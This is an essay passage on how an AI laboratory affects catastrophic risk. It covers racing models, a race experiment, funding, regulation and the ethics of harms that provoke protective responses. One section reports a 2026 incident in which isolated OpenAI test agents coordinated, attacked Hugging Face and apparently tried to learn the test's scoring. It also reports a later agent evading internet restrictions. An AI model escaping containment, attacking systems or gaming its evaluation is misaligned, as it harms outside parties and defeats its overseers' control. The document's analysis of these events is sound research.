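How rivals respond may depend on how many there are and what they stand to win. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, considers laboratories that all lose everything in a catastrophe. If there is no catastrophe, the winner of the race gets a prize worth Π, and every laboratory also keeps a business worth *B*. When one of *N* evenly matched laboratories slows down slightly, the others slow down too if Π/*B* is greater than *N*(*N* − 2), and speed up if it is smaller. For the others to slow down, the prize must be worth more than three times *B* with three laboratories and more than eight times *B* with four, so they are less likely to follow one laboratory's restraint when there are more of them.

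Gan also finds that risk rises with the number of laboratories. In his main calibration, the probability of catastrophe is 53% with two laboratories, 75% with three and 81% with four or five. If a common rule set the pace for all of them, the probability would be 6%. These figures depend on his assumptions and are not forecasts. He took the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of competition so that three laboratories would spend half their computing power on research that makes AI more capable.

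In the 2013 model, teams choose their safety level once and cannot respond to one another. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that watch each other and can adjust their speed at any time. Disaster becomes possible when the leading firm's technology gets ahead of a steadily rising safety threshold. The firms race if the risk is low, but if it is high, racing at full speed is no longer an equilibrium, and both can hold back because each knows the other would respond if it sped up. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities for a while, because a firm can build up a lead before its rival notices. Information about rivals is dangerous in the 2013 model but helps in this one, because firms can respond to what they see.

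Transparency can still backfire. In a related model, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a firm that stops can never restart, and each of two firms suspects the other might be a fanatic who will never stop. If trust is very low, both race until disaster strikes. At intermediate levels of trust, quicker detection can at first make things worse, because each firm prefers to wait for proof that the other has stopped. Once detection is fast enough, stopping becomes stable again.

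Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two players deciding when to deploy a powerful AI, where a failure by either causes each of them a loss of *D*. If they are equally safe, *D* doesn't affect the decision to go first, so even the risk of an enormous catastrophe deters neither player. If one player thinks it is safer than its rival, it has an extra reason to go first, which Tan calls the "saviour premium" and writes as *D*(π_self − π_rival), where π is the probability that a player's AI is safe. Suppose deployment costs 20, *D* is 100, and the winner takes the whole prize. A player who thinks both sides have a 90% chance of success will deploy first once the prize is worth about 22. If it thinks its rival's chance is only 80%, it will deploy first once the prize is worth about 11. Both players can have this extra reason to go first if each believes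 it is safer, even though at least one must be mistaken.

Tan's result assumes that if one player waits, the other will deploy anyway. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, one firm's restraint can keep the other from going ahead, and a high enough risk does discourage racing. So if one careful laboratory expects to calm its rivals and another feels forced to beat them, they may disagree mainly about whether those rivals would ever hold back.

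Firms may also wait for a rival to go first. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) study two firms that can either release a product now or test it privately first. An early release wins customers, which encourages both to release too soon. But if the products share the same weaknesses and private tests are poor, competition can instead cause delay, because each firm may wait to see what happens to the other's release. Waiting helps only if the second firm can survive the first firm's accident and learn from it, so this finding is less relevant to a catastrophe that leaves nobody to learn.

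### Evidence on haste

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, analysed the choices of 338 participants who played such a race in pairs. In each round, players chose between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player one step forward. An unsafe choice moved the player one and a half steps and paid more immediately, but it raised the chance of a setback if that player won or tied. The maximum chance of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round.

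The researchers had predicted that people facing a greater maximum risk would play more safely, and that people's general attitude to risk would predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction. They then looked for other patterns and found that people were more likely to play unsafely after their opponent had done so, with odds about 1.8 times as high in the most detailed analysis. People who were behind also tended to take more risks, but this result was weaker and statistically significant in only one of the two main versions of the analysis.

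The experiment gives only tentative support to the idea that one competitor's haste leads others to rush, because the researchers found the pattern after their planned tests had failed. It also can't show what happens when a new competitor enters, since every race had two players. And a setback in the experiment hurt only the player who had taken the risks, whereas a catastrophe would hurt everyone.

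*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes AI developers who respond to a competitor's breakthrough by rushing out their own product, often cutting planned safety evaluations short. Measuring how a new rival affects testing would require data on how long firms planned to test and how long they actually tested, before and after the rival appeared. It would also require data on similar firms that faced no new rival, since testing may also get shorter because the tests improve.

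### Imitation, staff and money

Competitors can also copy an institution's practices. This lowers risk if the practice makes the work safer and is cheap enough to adopt, or if customers and insurers begin to expect it. For example, a laboratory that invites outside inspectors makes it harder for others to claim that inspection is impractical. But rivals may copy the dangerous technique without the precautions, or adopt a safety policy and not follow it. In the race experiment, people were more likely to switch to safe play when their opponent had just played safe, which suggests that caution can spread as well as haste. The experiment did not test whether organisations copy one another's safety procedures. Finding the same procedure at two firms would not be enough to show copying, since both might have adopted it because of the same accident or law.

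Even genuine safety work can lead laboratories to move faster. In Gan's model, if every laboratory had to devote 25% of its computing power to safety instead of 5%, the risk would fall from 75% to 54%. But because safety work makes speed less dangerous, the laboratories would also raise the share they devote to making AI more capable from 50% to 75%, which would cancel part of the benefit.

The participant who asked about baselines in the 2020 forum discussion thought OpenAI's main effects were on the people it hired and those it did not hire. The first of three such effects is on *resources*. If Dr Light's research makes the world safer and Dr Wily's makes it more dangerous, it is good to give Dr Light money and computers and bad to give them to Dr Wily. But refusing Dr Wily may achieve little if he can get the same resources elsewhere.

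Another effect is *direction*. Some researchers enjoy improving a technique and don't much mind what it is for, so an employer can put them to work on cancer detection or missile guidance. They may also prefer to publish their results but accept a manager's decision to wait. The last effect is *osmosis*. Many technical people pick up their opinions about risk from colleagues, so a laboratory could make hundreds of researchers more cautious or more dismissive of caution, depending on how careful it is.

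These effects continue after people leave. Former employees may bring a rival good habits, or the knowledge it needed to catch up.

The effect of an institution's fundraising on risk depends mainly on where the money would otherwise have gone. Suppose an institution raises $1 billion, of which $700 million would otherwise have gone to less careful rivals. Those rivals then have $700 million less and the field as a whole has $300 million more, which could reduce risk. But if the institution's success leads other investors to put $2 billion into those rivals, they end up with $1.3 billion more than they would have had without the institution.

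### Knowledge, public attention and regulation

Publishing a way to do dangerous work faster brings everyone closer to the danger, including people who could not have got there alone. Safety findings are usually better to share, because every competitor can use them to make the work safer, but they can also encourage haste. In Gan's model, making safety research 25% more productive would lower the risk from 75% to 63% if the laboratories kept to the same speed, but they speed up, so it falls only to 66%.

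Gan finds that publishing everything could end the race. If all laboratories released their capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each would bear the full danger its own research adds, so they would slow to the pace a common rule would set. But part of the race returns if they publish late or keep some work private, and publishing also lets foreign rivals read the findings. The result also assumes that everyone who can use the findings wants to avoid a catastrophe, whereas instructions for making a deadly virus could reach someone who doesn't.

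An institution can also change what the public pays attention to. If it explains a danger clearly, people may demand precautions and governments may fund protective research. But a demonstration that frightens some people may show others that the technology works and is worth having. An institution that hurries may become more secretive. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that secrecy would make public debate about the risks harder, and that racing would make it harder for rival powers to cooperate on safety research.

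Regulation can reach competitors who would ignore a good example. It lowers risk most when it covers those who would take over the work if one institution stopped. An institution can help by showing officials which safety rules are workable, and it may have selfish reasons to do so. UChicago Harris reports that Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors think firms may support common rules because they relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up with competitors.

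Competition can also weaken regulation. An anonymous expert quoted in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, said that races increase lobbying for deregulation. Officials may relax because they trust one careful institution and overlook the others, or refuse to restrict it because they fear another country will get ahead. A rule can also address the wrong behaviour. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed a White House accord that covers safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed. Gan calculates that such an agreement could reduce risk through better safety work but would not slow the race, because each company would still gain as much from going faster.

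### Distant effects and double counting

An institution's effects can grow as other actors react to one another, though people sometimes dismiss these responses because they are several steps removed from anything the institution did. Suppose a new competitor leads one laboratory to cut four weeks from its safety testing. A second laboratory responds by cutting two weeks, and the two keep reacting to each other, with each cut half the size of the last. The cuts would total eight weeks, four of which would be reactions to earlier cuts. If each cut were instead nine-tenths the size of the last, the total would be 40 weeks, of which 36 would be reactions.

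An indirect effect is usually less certain than a direct one, because any step in the chain might fail, but it can be large enough to make up for this. Suppose a laboratory's own work adds 0.1 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe, and there is a 5% chance that its warnings lead to a treaty that lowers the risk by 4 points. The possible treaty lowers the expected risk by 0.2 points, twice what the laboratory's work adds.

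An analyst can also easily count the same response twice. Suppose a rival hires three of an institution's safety engineers, they introduce the institution's testing procedure, and this lowers the risk by two points. If the analyst lists those two points under both staff movement and imitation, the institution gets credit for four. But the rival made only one change, and it would not have made that change without the engineers.

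Double counting can happen even when the two causes are different. Gan considers three laboratories that race for two reasons: each wants the prize for finishing first, and each bears only a third of the danger that its own haste adds. Removing only the competition for the prize would lower the risk from 75% to 12%, a fall of 63 percentage points, and removing only the second cause would lower it to 33%, a fall of 42. These add up to 105 points, but removing both causes lowers the risk by only 69 points, to 6%. Each cause makes the other more harmful, so each calculation includes the damage they do in combination. Competition for the prize therefore accounts for 91% of the 69 points if one removes it first, and 39% if one removes it second. The average, 65%, is the Shapley value of competition for the prize as a share of the total.

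One can avoid both kinds of double counting by listing the other actors instead of the channels and asking what each would do with and without the institution. One then makes a single risk estimate that includes all of those changes, instead of adding up a separate figure for each channel.

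## Whether a harmful act becomes good through the response it provokes

An institution that does harm directly can still lower catastrophic risk if it alarms or provokes other people into protective action. The participant who asked about baselines in the 2020 forum discussion gave an example involving DeepMind, an AI laboratory now owned by Google. Suppose that OpenAI's founders started it in reaction to DeepMind, that OpenAI will succeed in building beneficial AI, and that DeepMind would have failed. In that case, DeepMind's direct effect on the risk was harmful, but its total effect was good, because OpenAI would not have existed without it.

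To illustrate how hard total effects are to predict, the participant compared the example to a story about the mathematician Andrei Markov. In the version the participant had heard, Markov greatly advanced the field by finding a counterexample to a rival's claim. The rival was Pavel Nekrasov, who held that the average of many events settles down only if the events are independent. In 1906 Markov described sequences in which each event depends on the one before, and showed that their averages can settle down too. Scientists and engineers now use these "Markov chains" constantly, so Nekrasov's mistake turned out to be useful, but it would be odd to conclude that he was right to make it.

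The participant did not claim that DeepMind had acted rightly either. Someone who wanted to reach that conclusion would need an argument like this:

1. The harmful act caused a protective response.
2. The response prevented more harm than the act did.
3. An act is right if its total effects are good.

The argument's conclusion is that the harmful act was right. The protective act in its first premise is a *provoked response*. Invented figures illustrate how the argument is supposed to work.

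| Harmful act | Protective response | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | 13% |
| yes | no | 15% |
| yes | yes | 10% |
| no | yes | 8% |

The act adds two percentage points of risk and the response removes five. If nobody would have responded without the act, risk is 10% with the act and would have been 13% without it, so the act's net impact is −3 points.

### Boulders, bombs and chains of causes

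The argument needs the harmful act to have caused the extra safety as well as the response. Suppose the act caused the response and the response caused the extra safety. Concluding that the act caused the extra safety assumes that causation is *transitive*, meaning that if A causes B and B causes C, then A always causes C.

Several well-known cases suggest that a threat does not cause someone's safety just by provoking the response that keeps them safe. A boulder comes loose above a hiker, who sees it, ducks, and survives. The boulder caused him to duck, and ducking caused him to survive, but it sounds absurd to say that the boulder caused him to survive. Yablo (2000), in *Advertisement for a Sketch of an Outline of a Proto-Theory of Causation*, retells a case by Hartry Field in which someone puts a bomb under Suzy's chair. She notices it and flees, and a doctor later finds her in good health.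 Alerting her to the danger doesn't count as help from the bomb because, as Yablo points out, "the danger is the bomb". In a case by Ned Hall, the response comes from other people. Cultists receive orders to assassinate you, security officers arrest them at the airport, and you spend a quiet evening at home, but you hardly owe that evening to the orders.

Hitchcock (2001), in *The Intransitivity of Causation Revealed in Equations and Graphs*, offers a test that explains these judgements. The test is whether the outcome would have been different if the first event had not happened but everything along the other routes to the outcome had stayed as it actually was. In one of his cases, a trainee assassin shoots a victim while a supervisor stands ready to shoot if the trainee loses his nerve. The victim would have died anyway. But if the trainee had not fired and the supervisor had also not fired,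 as he actually did not, the victim would have lived, so the trainee's shot caused the death.

The boulder fails this test. Let *B* be 1 if the boulder falls, *D* be 1 if the hiker ducks, and *S* be 1 if he survives, with each 0 otherwise. He ducks if and only if the boulder falls, so *D* = *B*. He survives if the boulder does not fall or if he ducks, so *S* = max(1 − *B*, *D*). Changing *B* from 1 to 0 leaves *S* at 1, whether *D* changes or stays at 1.

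In *Causation As Influence*, the philosopher David Lewis defends the transitivity of causation. He describes such cases as contests in which Black makes a move, Red counters it, and Red wins. In his view, Black's move caused Red's victory, because it determined which of two routes led there. Historians reason this way when they trace an event back through a chain of causes. Lewis thinks we resist the conclusion partly because moves like Black's usually help Black, and partly because we expect an effect to depend on its cause. But he grants that Black's move "didn't matter", since Red would have won more easily without it.

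The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) describes this debate as hard to settle, partly because Lewis's theory relies on transitivity to handle backup causes like the supervisor. If Hitchcock is right, the chain doesn't show that the harmful act caused the benefit. Even if Lewis is right and the act did cause it, everyone might have been just as safe without the act.

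DeepMind's case differs from the boulder's because, by stipulation, there would have been no beneficial AI without DeepMind. The hiker's case would be similar if the near miss led him to buy a helmet that saved him from a falling stone a week later. Without the boulder, the stone would have killed him. A provoked response can therefore make an act beneficial on balance only if it does more than cancel the danger the act created. In the table, two of the five points that the response removes only offset the act.

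A harmful act may also affect a response without affecting how much good the response does. In a case by Douglas Ehring, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, Jones puts potassium salts into a fire, the flame turns purple, and the purple flame ignites something nearby. A flame of any colour would have ignited it. Similarly, a scandal might determine the name of a new safety agency and the month it opens, although the legislature was going to create one anyway. Without the scandal, the agency would have a different name, but people would be just as well protected.

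### Responses that other people choose

Unlike someone who ducks by reflex, the founders of OpenAI chose what to do, and one might think that their free choice breaks the causal chain and leaves DeepMind with none of the credit. Lawyers use a similar idea. In their 1959 book *Causation in the Law*, H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued that a free and deliberate act by a second person usually ends the first person's causal responsibility for what follows.

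That rule would have to apply to bad responses as well as good ones. If a government's free decision to add safeguards doesn't count in a laboratory's favour, rival laboratories' free decision to cut corners shouldn't count against it, and much of the case against starting a race disappears. The rule also has an odd result when the response isn't entirely free. Hart and Honoré did not treat an act done under threat as fully voluntary, and people who act to save themselves from serious danger may have little real choice. So the more dangerous an institution's conduct was, the stronger its claim to have caused the response.

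In *Against Animal Replaceability*, Miguel proposes a stricter rule for consequentialists, under which the consequences of a *sequence* of actions are never consequences of the individual actions in it. He is arguing against the view that a farmer may kill an animal with a good life ahead of it if this leads to the creation of another animal whose life will be at least as good. Miguel answers that killing an animal does not by itself create a new one, because someone also has to breed the parents and care for the young. The new animal's life results from the whole sequence, so on this rule it cannot justify the killing.

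Miguel supports the rule with a case of "value sabotage". Suppose a stranger will kill someone if you save another person's life. If that death counts as a consequence of your rescue, the stranger may have made it wrong for you to save a life. Miguel finds it just as odd that a stranger could make a bad act permissible. He thinks pushing a woman in the street would be permissible if the push happened to make a bullet miss her, but not because somebody has decided to do her a favour if you push her. By his rule, OpenAI's success could not count in DeepMind's favour, because it also depended on what OpenAI's founders and staff did.

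The rule excludes too much. Miguel discusses Jones, who lies to a would-be murderer and so saves the intended victim. Under the rule, Jones deceived the would-be murderer but did not save a life, because whether anyone died also depended on what the would-be murderer did. A consequentialist who accepts this loses the main reason for telling the lie. Likewise, if a laboratory publishes instructions for making a deadly virus and a terrorist follows them, the rule implies that the deaths are not consequences of publication. Nobody could assess catastrophic risk that way, since most of the danger in publishing comes from what readers do next.

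The sabotage case is also less troubling once we ask what you knew. Nobody could reasonably blame you for the rescue if you couldn't have known about the stranger, but if you knew he would kill five people because you had saved one, you would have a strong reason to deal with him first. Miguel argues that people can't choose sequences that include other people's actions, because they don't know how others will act. He admits he has no answer for coordinated actions, where everyone has agreed what to do. Institutions can sometimes predict reactions even without an agreement. For example, a company that sues a competitor can be fairly sure the competitor will hire lawyers.

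### Whether the response needed the harm

Markov chains might well have appeared without Nekrasov. Within a few years of Markov's paper, the physicists Paul and Tatiana Ehrenfest were using what we would now call Markov chains to model the exchange of heat, and Henri Poincaré was using them to analyse card shuffling.

If a response was likely to come anyway, the second premise is doubtful. Suppose the harmful act is certain to provoke the response, but the response had a probability *p* of coming without it. The expected risk without the act is then 13 − 5*p* per cent, compared with 10% with it, so the act lowers the risk only if *p* is below 60%. If *p* is 80%, the risk without the act is 9%, and the act raises it by one percentage point even though people respond as its defenders say. In general, if an act adds *a* points of risk and the response removes *b*, the act lowers the risk only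 if it raises the probability of the response by more than *a*/*b*, here 40 percentage points.

Sometimes the act only makes the response come sooner. If the response would remove its five points evenly over a hundred years, starting it ten years early removes an extra half point, which is a quarter of what the act adds.

The second premise can also be true but misleading, because the same response might have been possible without the harm. Miguel gives an example that doesn't depend on his restriction. In 2017 someone shot a lynx that had escaped from an animal park in Wales. If another lynx had been born at the park immediately afterwards and lived an equally good life, that would not have made up for the shooting. The birth would not have depended on the shooting, and it would have been better to have both animals. For a consequentialist, a good result justifies a harm only if the agent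 could not have achieved the result without the harm.

In the table, the risk is lowest, at 8%, when the response happens without the harmful act. An institution can't simply choose that outcome, but it can often try to bring it about by publishing a warning or demonstrating the danger privately to officials. With the table's figures, a harmless warning is better than the harmful act if the warning has more than a 60% chance of producing the same response.

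Defenders of a harmful act may reply that a warning would probably have failed, because people ignore warnings until somebody gets hurt. That is sometimes true, but the argument is more convincing if the institution tried a warning first.

### A good result without a right act

The third premise treats several different judgements as one. Suppose a man punches a stranger in the jaw. At the hospital, doctors X-ray her jaw, find an early tumour and remove it in time. Without the punch, she would not have had an X-ray until it was too late. She can be glad that it happened, and judged by its results, it was good that it happened. The man was still wrong to hit her, given what he could have expected, and he deserves no credit for the surgery, because he was only trying to hurt her.

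A founder in DeepMind's position could not have known ex ante that any response would be protective. A new rival might also start a race. Suppose there was a 30% chance of the response that removes five points, a 30% chance of a reaction that adds three, and a 40% chance of no reaction. The expected change in risk would have been

2 − (0.3 × 5) + (0.3 × 3) = +1.4 points.

On these figures, the founder should have expected to raise the risk, even if the protective response came and the risk ended up three points lower. We cannot yet judge by actual results, because OpenAI's future success is only an assumption in the example.

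A consequentialist can accept most of these replies. A response that would have come anyway is not an effect of the act, an act is not the best option if a warning would have done better, and praise is a separate matter from rightness. Most consequentialists also judge by what the agent could foresee. But traditional consequentialists have to count a response even if other people freely chose it or it took several actions. If an institution has good evidence that its harmful act will provoke a response that prevents more harm than the act causes, and no other option has better expected results, they have to call the act right. Those who judge by actual consequences also have to say that the man was right to punch the stranger if nothing else he could have done would have got her to hospital in time, though they can still blame him for it. People who accept constraints can reject both conclusions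 because they hold that one may not harm some people as a means of helping them or others.

### Accidents as warnings

People who study dangerous technologies sometimes hope for a "warning shot", an accident frightening enough to make governments act but small enough to recover from. The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania looks like a good example. On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators misunderstood what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the reactor core melted. The containment building held, and very little radiation reached the public.

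A presidential commission under the mathematician John Kemeny criticised the operators' training, the plant's procedures, and the attitudes of both the industry and its regulator. Before the end of the year, the utilities had set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect plants and share lessons. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission then demanded better training, control rooms and emergency plans. The accident clearly caused these reforms, at least in the form they took. Whether it also ended new reactor orders in the United States is less clear, because orders had already collapsed in the mid-1970s.

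In September 1977, eighteen months before the accident at Three Mile Island, the same kind of valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, a similar plant in Ohio, and the operators there also cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was running at only 9% of full power, and the operators recognised the problem before it did any damage. An engineer at the company that had designed both reactors warned his colleagues that the same mistake at full power could uncover the core, and asked for clearer instructions for operators. The company had not sent those instructions to Three Mile Island by the time of the accident.

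This history supports the view that people respond only to real damage, since they had largely ignored a near miss. But the designers could have sent out the instructions at any time and gained at least part of the benefit without the accident, so they cannot justify their inaction by pointing to the reforms. A campaigner who had spent years asking for better training had no such power, and could more reasonably be glad afterwards that a limited accident had finally brought it about.

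Luck also helped limit the accident, so anyone judging beforehand would have to count the chance of a much worse one. Its effects were mostly local, and the industry did not set up a worldwide counterpart to the American institute until 1989, three years after the far more serious accident at Chernobyl.

### The attack on Hugging Face

From 11 to 13 July 2026, AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its August report, the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

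*Brief independent investigation*, published the same month by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking abilities and had meant to keep them isolated. But about 1,200 of them exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. METR thought the agents' main aim was to understand how the test's scoring worked. The incident showed that a leading laboratory could lose control of a large number of agents, though it was nothing like a catastrophe.

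Within three months, several laboratories had paused some of their work and officials had begun asking questions. Not all of this was a response to the attack. In September, Axios reported in *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an investigation into the attack. That investigation would not exist without the attack. At the end of September, an official confirmed that the Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other laboratories. But according to another Axios report that month, *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety*, the commission had started before OpenAI disclosed the incident, so the disclosure can't have prompted it.

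OpenAI's own restraint is harder to attribute to the attack. On 18 August it announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. It also kept its largest planned training run of that kind on hold until 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*. The attack was very probably one reason. But OpenAI had said on 7 August that it could not rule out a critical level of capability in its next model, and that it had paused work on the model that did not meet stronger controls, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*. Tests of the new model might have led to some of the same caution even if nobody had attacked Hugging Face.

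In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, Anthropic announced that it had halted external tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. A month earlier, it had disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's July report *Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. Those break-ins would have been a reason to pause regardless of what had happened at OpenAI.

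The August measures did not solve the problem. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, an OpenAI agent in training got around restrictions on its internet access on 20 September, and OpenAI then paused most work in which its most capable models use tools. The Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents probed American government websites. The July attack may have made OpenAI more willing to pause, but OpenAI had more recent reasons under either account.

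To call the July attack good on balance, one would need to show that it led to lasting safeguards that would not otherwise have arrived in time. A pause of a few weeks lowers the risk only if people use it to fix something, or if it postpones a danger until they are better prepared. Even strong evidence that the attack led to such safeguards would not justify OpenAI's decision to run the test with such weak isolation, unless OpenAI had good reason at the time to expect both the attack and the reforms, and had no safer way to bring the reforms about.

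### Rewarding people for causing a scare

If institutions got credit for the reactions they provoked, they would have less reason to prevent accidents. Suppose a laboratory can spend $10 million on containment that would prevent an accident costing other people $50 million. If it has to pay for the damage, it will buy the containment. But if a court deducted from the damages the value of the safeguards that the accident prompted, say $60 million, the laboratory would owe nothing and could save its $10 million. A more frightening accident would earn a larger deduction. The laboratory could also lobby against the safeguards and still claim credit for prompting them.

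Dividing the credit by Shapley value doesn't solve this problem. Suppose the response in the earlier table is impossible without the harmful act. The act raises the risk by two points if it comes first and lowers it by three if people are already prepared to respond. Its Shapley value is the average, −0.5, so the people who created the danger would still get credit for reducing the risk by half a point. The responders' value is −2.5.

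A consequentialist can withhold that credit even in the rare case where the harmful act was right, because praising or paying someone also has consequences. It makes more sense to reward people for revealing dangers before anyone gets hurt. Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential reporting system for American aviation, and pilots who report an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. The protection does not cover accidents or deliberate violations.

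## Moral limits that a good total does not remove

Suppose everyone accepts that the risk of catastrophe is 12% with a laboratory and 13% without it. Philosophers who accept moral constraints may still object to how the laboratory achieves this reduction. It might harm people itself, use them merely as a means, endanger them without their consent, or help others do wrong. Consequentialists think these facts matter only if they affect the total of good and harm, and they have a reply to each objection.

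### Doing harm and allowing it

According to the *doctrine of doing and allowing*, the reasons against doing harm are stronger than the reasons against allowing an equal harm. In a case by the philosopher Philippa Foot, you are driving along a narrow path to rescue five people from the incoming tide, and someone on the path can't get out of your way. You will kill them if you drive on, but the five will drown if you stop. Most people think you should stop.

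In *The Paralysis Argument*, MacAskill and Mogensen (2019) agree with Shelly Kagan that the doctrine can't fully explain this judgement, because driving on would also actively benefit five people. A full explanation also needs a *harm-benefit asymmetry*, meaning that the reasons against harming people are stronger than the reasons to give others equally large benefits.

A laboratory can be in the same position as the driver. If one of its viruses escapes and kills a thousand people, the laboratory has killed them. If the founders had never opened it and a rival's virus had killed two thousand, they would only have allowed those deaths. On these principles, the thousand deaths could count more against opening the laboratory than the two thousand count in favour of it.

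Consequentialists reply that people who might catch a virus have no reason to care which laboratory it came from. If moral constraints exist to protect potential victims, it is odd for them to require a choice that produces more victims. A consequentialist can still favour a strong presumption against doing harm, because people who expect harm to lead to good are often mistaken. But that presumption is meant to guard against bad forecasts, and in this case everyone accepts the forecast.

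The distinction between doing and allowing harm is also hard to apply when an institution's past actions created the danger. Unruh, in *Letting Climate Change*, discusses cases of "letting oneself do harm", which fall somewhere between the two. For example, a laboratory might send out samples, later find that they are infectious, and fail to recall them. The failure is an omission, but the laboratory started the process that will hurt people. Similarly, a laboratory that closes and abandons its freezers can't plausibly claim that it merely allowed a later leak from them.

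### Harm as a means and harm as a side effect

Under the doctrine of double effect, it can be permissible to cause harm as a foreseen side effect of pursuing a good end, even though it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to that end. The good must also be large enough to justify the harm. *The ethics of harming* (2024), a dissertation that defends constraints, gives the example of hurling a bystander onto a live grenade to shield five strangers. Most people find this much worse than diverting a runaway tram from five people towards one. The bystander's body is what shields the strangers, whereas diverting the tram would save the five even if the other track were empty.

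If a laboratory studies viruses and foresees a small chance of a leak, any deaths from a leak would be a side effect of its work. A laboratory that deliberately released a virus in one town to frighten governments into preparing for pandemics would be using the town's inhabitants. The doctrine of double effect would condemn the deliberate release far more strongly, even if the expected numbers of deaths and of lives saved were the same in both cases. Provoking a response is therefore especially hard to defend when the institution caused the harm for that purpose.

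Consequentialists answer that intentions matter mainly as a guide to later conduct. A director who wants a frightening accident will try again if nobody notices the first, while one for whom leaks are an unwelcome side effect will repair the equipment. Consequentialists also question what counts as a means. The first director could claim that the plan required only fear, since false newspaper reports of deaths would have worked equally well. By the same reasoning, the person who throws the bystander onto the grenade needs only a body in the way, not a death. The philosopher Warren Quinn, who defended a version of double effect, asked instead whether a plan depends on *involving* the victims. The director's plan does, so the excuse fails on Quinn's version.

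### Risk without consent

Institutions more often expose people to risk than harm anyone for certain. McCarthy observes in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks* that we need a person's consent to impose some risks on her but not others. We may drive past a pedestrian without her permission, for example, but not play Russian roulette with her. McCarthy adds that, at least in some cases, whoever imposes a risk must compensate anyone it harms. After a large enough catastrophe, there might be nobody left to pay or receive compensation, so an institution that risks one can't rely on paying compensation later.

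A limit, such as a 1% chance of death, is a simple way to separate the two kinds of risk, but whether it permits a project can depend on what else the same institution runs. If a laboratory has two projects that each carry an independent risk of 0.6%, the limit allows it to run either one but not both, because their combined risk is about 1.2%. The laboratory could get around the limit by splitting into two companies, each running one project.

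Requiring everyone's consent would be worse, because no institution can ask eight billion people, and if it could, a single refusal would block even a project that made everyone safer. People also haven't consented to the 13% risk they would face without the laboratory.

The laboratory's best answer is that it lowers each person's risk. An option is *ex ante Pareto superior* if it is at least as good in expectation for everyone and better for someone. If the laboratory lowers everyone's risk from 13% to 12%, nobody can object to it on grounds of their own safety.

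MacAskill and Mogensen doubt that this is enough, citing a case from the philosopher Frances Kamm. A community is considering buying an ambulance whose computer disables the brakes whenever running over a pedestrian is the only way to save a larger number of patients on board. Everyone is equally likely to be a patient or a pedestrian, so the ambulance would make everyone safer. MacAskill and Mogensen think it would still be wrong to use it, for the same reason that Foot's driver has to stop. A consequentialist would buy the ambulance, and could truthfully tell anyone it might hit that it had improved her chances. If it halved everyone's risk of dying young, refusing to buy it would be hard to justify to the people who would die as a result.

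The laboratory's answer works only if the risk falls for each person, not just on average. Suppose the laboratory's neighbours face an extra two-point risk from leaks, along with the one-point reduction that everyone gets. Their risk rises from 13% to 14%, and they can complain that they are being put in more danger to make other people safer. Other objections concern who has the authority to decide. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks that no private company should impose risks of this kind. Approval from a legislature might meet that objection at home, but the legislature would not represent people in other countries.

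### Whether good deeds can offset bad ones

People who fly sometimes pay for trees to absorb the carbon their flight emits. An institution that adds some risk but removes more might similarly claim to have offset the risk it adds. In *Carbon Offsetting*, Baras (2022) denies that emitting and offsetting is morally equivalent to not emitting. He disputes both that the net result is the same and that only the net result matters.

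Foerster's *Moral Offsetting* considers the more general claim that good actions can offset bad ones. His main example is Jeff, who stops being vegetarian and donates an extra $200 a year to animal charities because he calculates that the donation prevents as much harm as his meat-eating causes. If the donation offsets the wrongness of eating meat, Jeff does nothing wrong. If it offsets only the blameworthiness, he still does something wrong but is no worse a person overall.

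For Foerster, a good action offsets a bad one only if the bad action did harm and the good action was possible without the bad one. Leaving a child at football practice would be wrong if you never collected her, but collecting her doesn't offset a harm, because leaving her there did none. If you have to step on someone's foot to rescue five people, the rescue justifies the step in the ordinary way. Similarly, a laboratory that can develop a vaccine only by growing a virus can justify growing it without appealing to offsetting. But if a laboratory runs risky experiments to please investors, and could have developed the vaccine without them, it would have to appeal to offsetting to justify them.

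Consequentialists disagree about such a laboratory as they do about Professor Procrastinate. Possibilists think Jeff acts wrongly, because he could both donate the money and avoid meat. Actualists can allow him to eat meat if he would in fact donate less as a vegetarian. Foerster thinks Kantian ethics mostly rules out offsetting wrongness, because it forbids treating anyone merely as a means, and helping one person does not change how you treated another.

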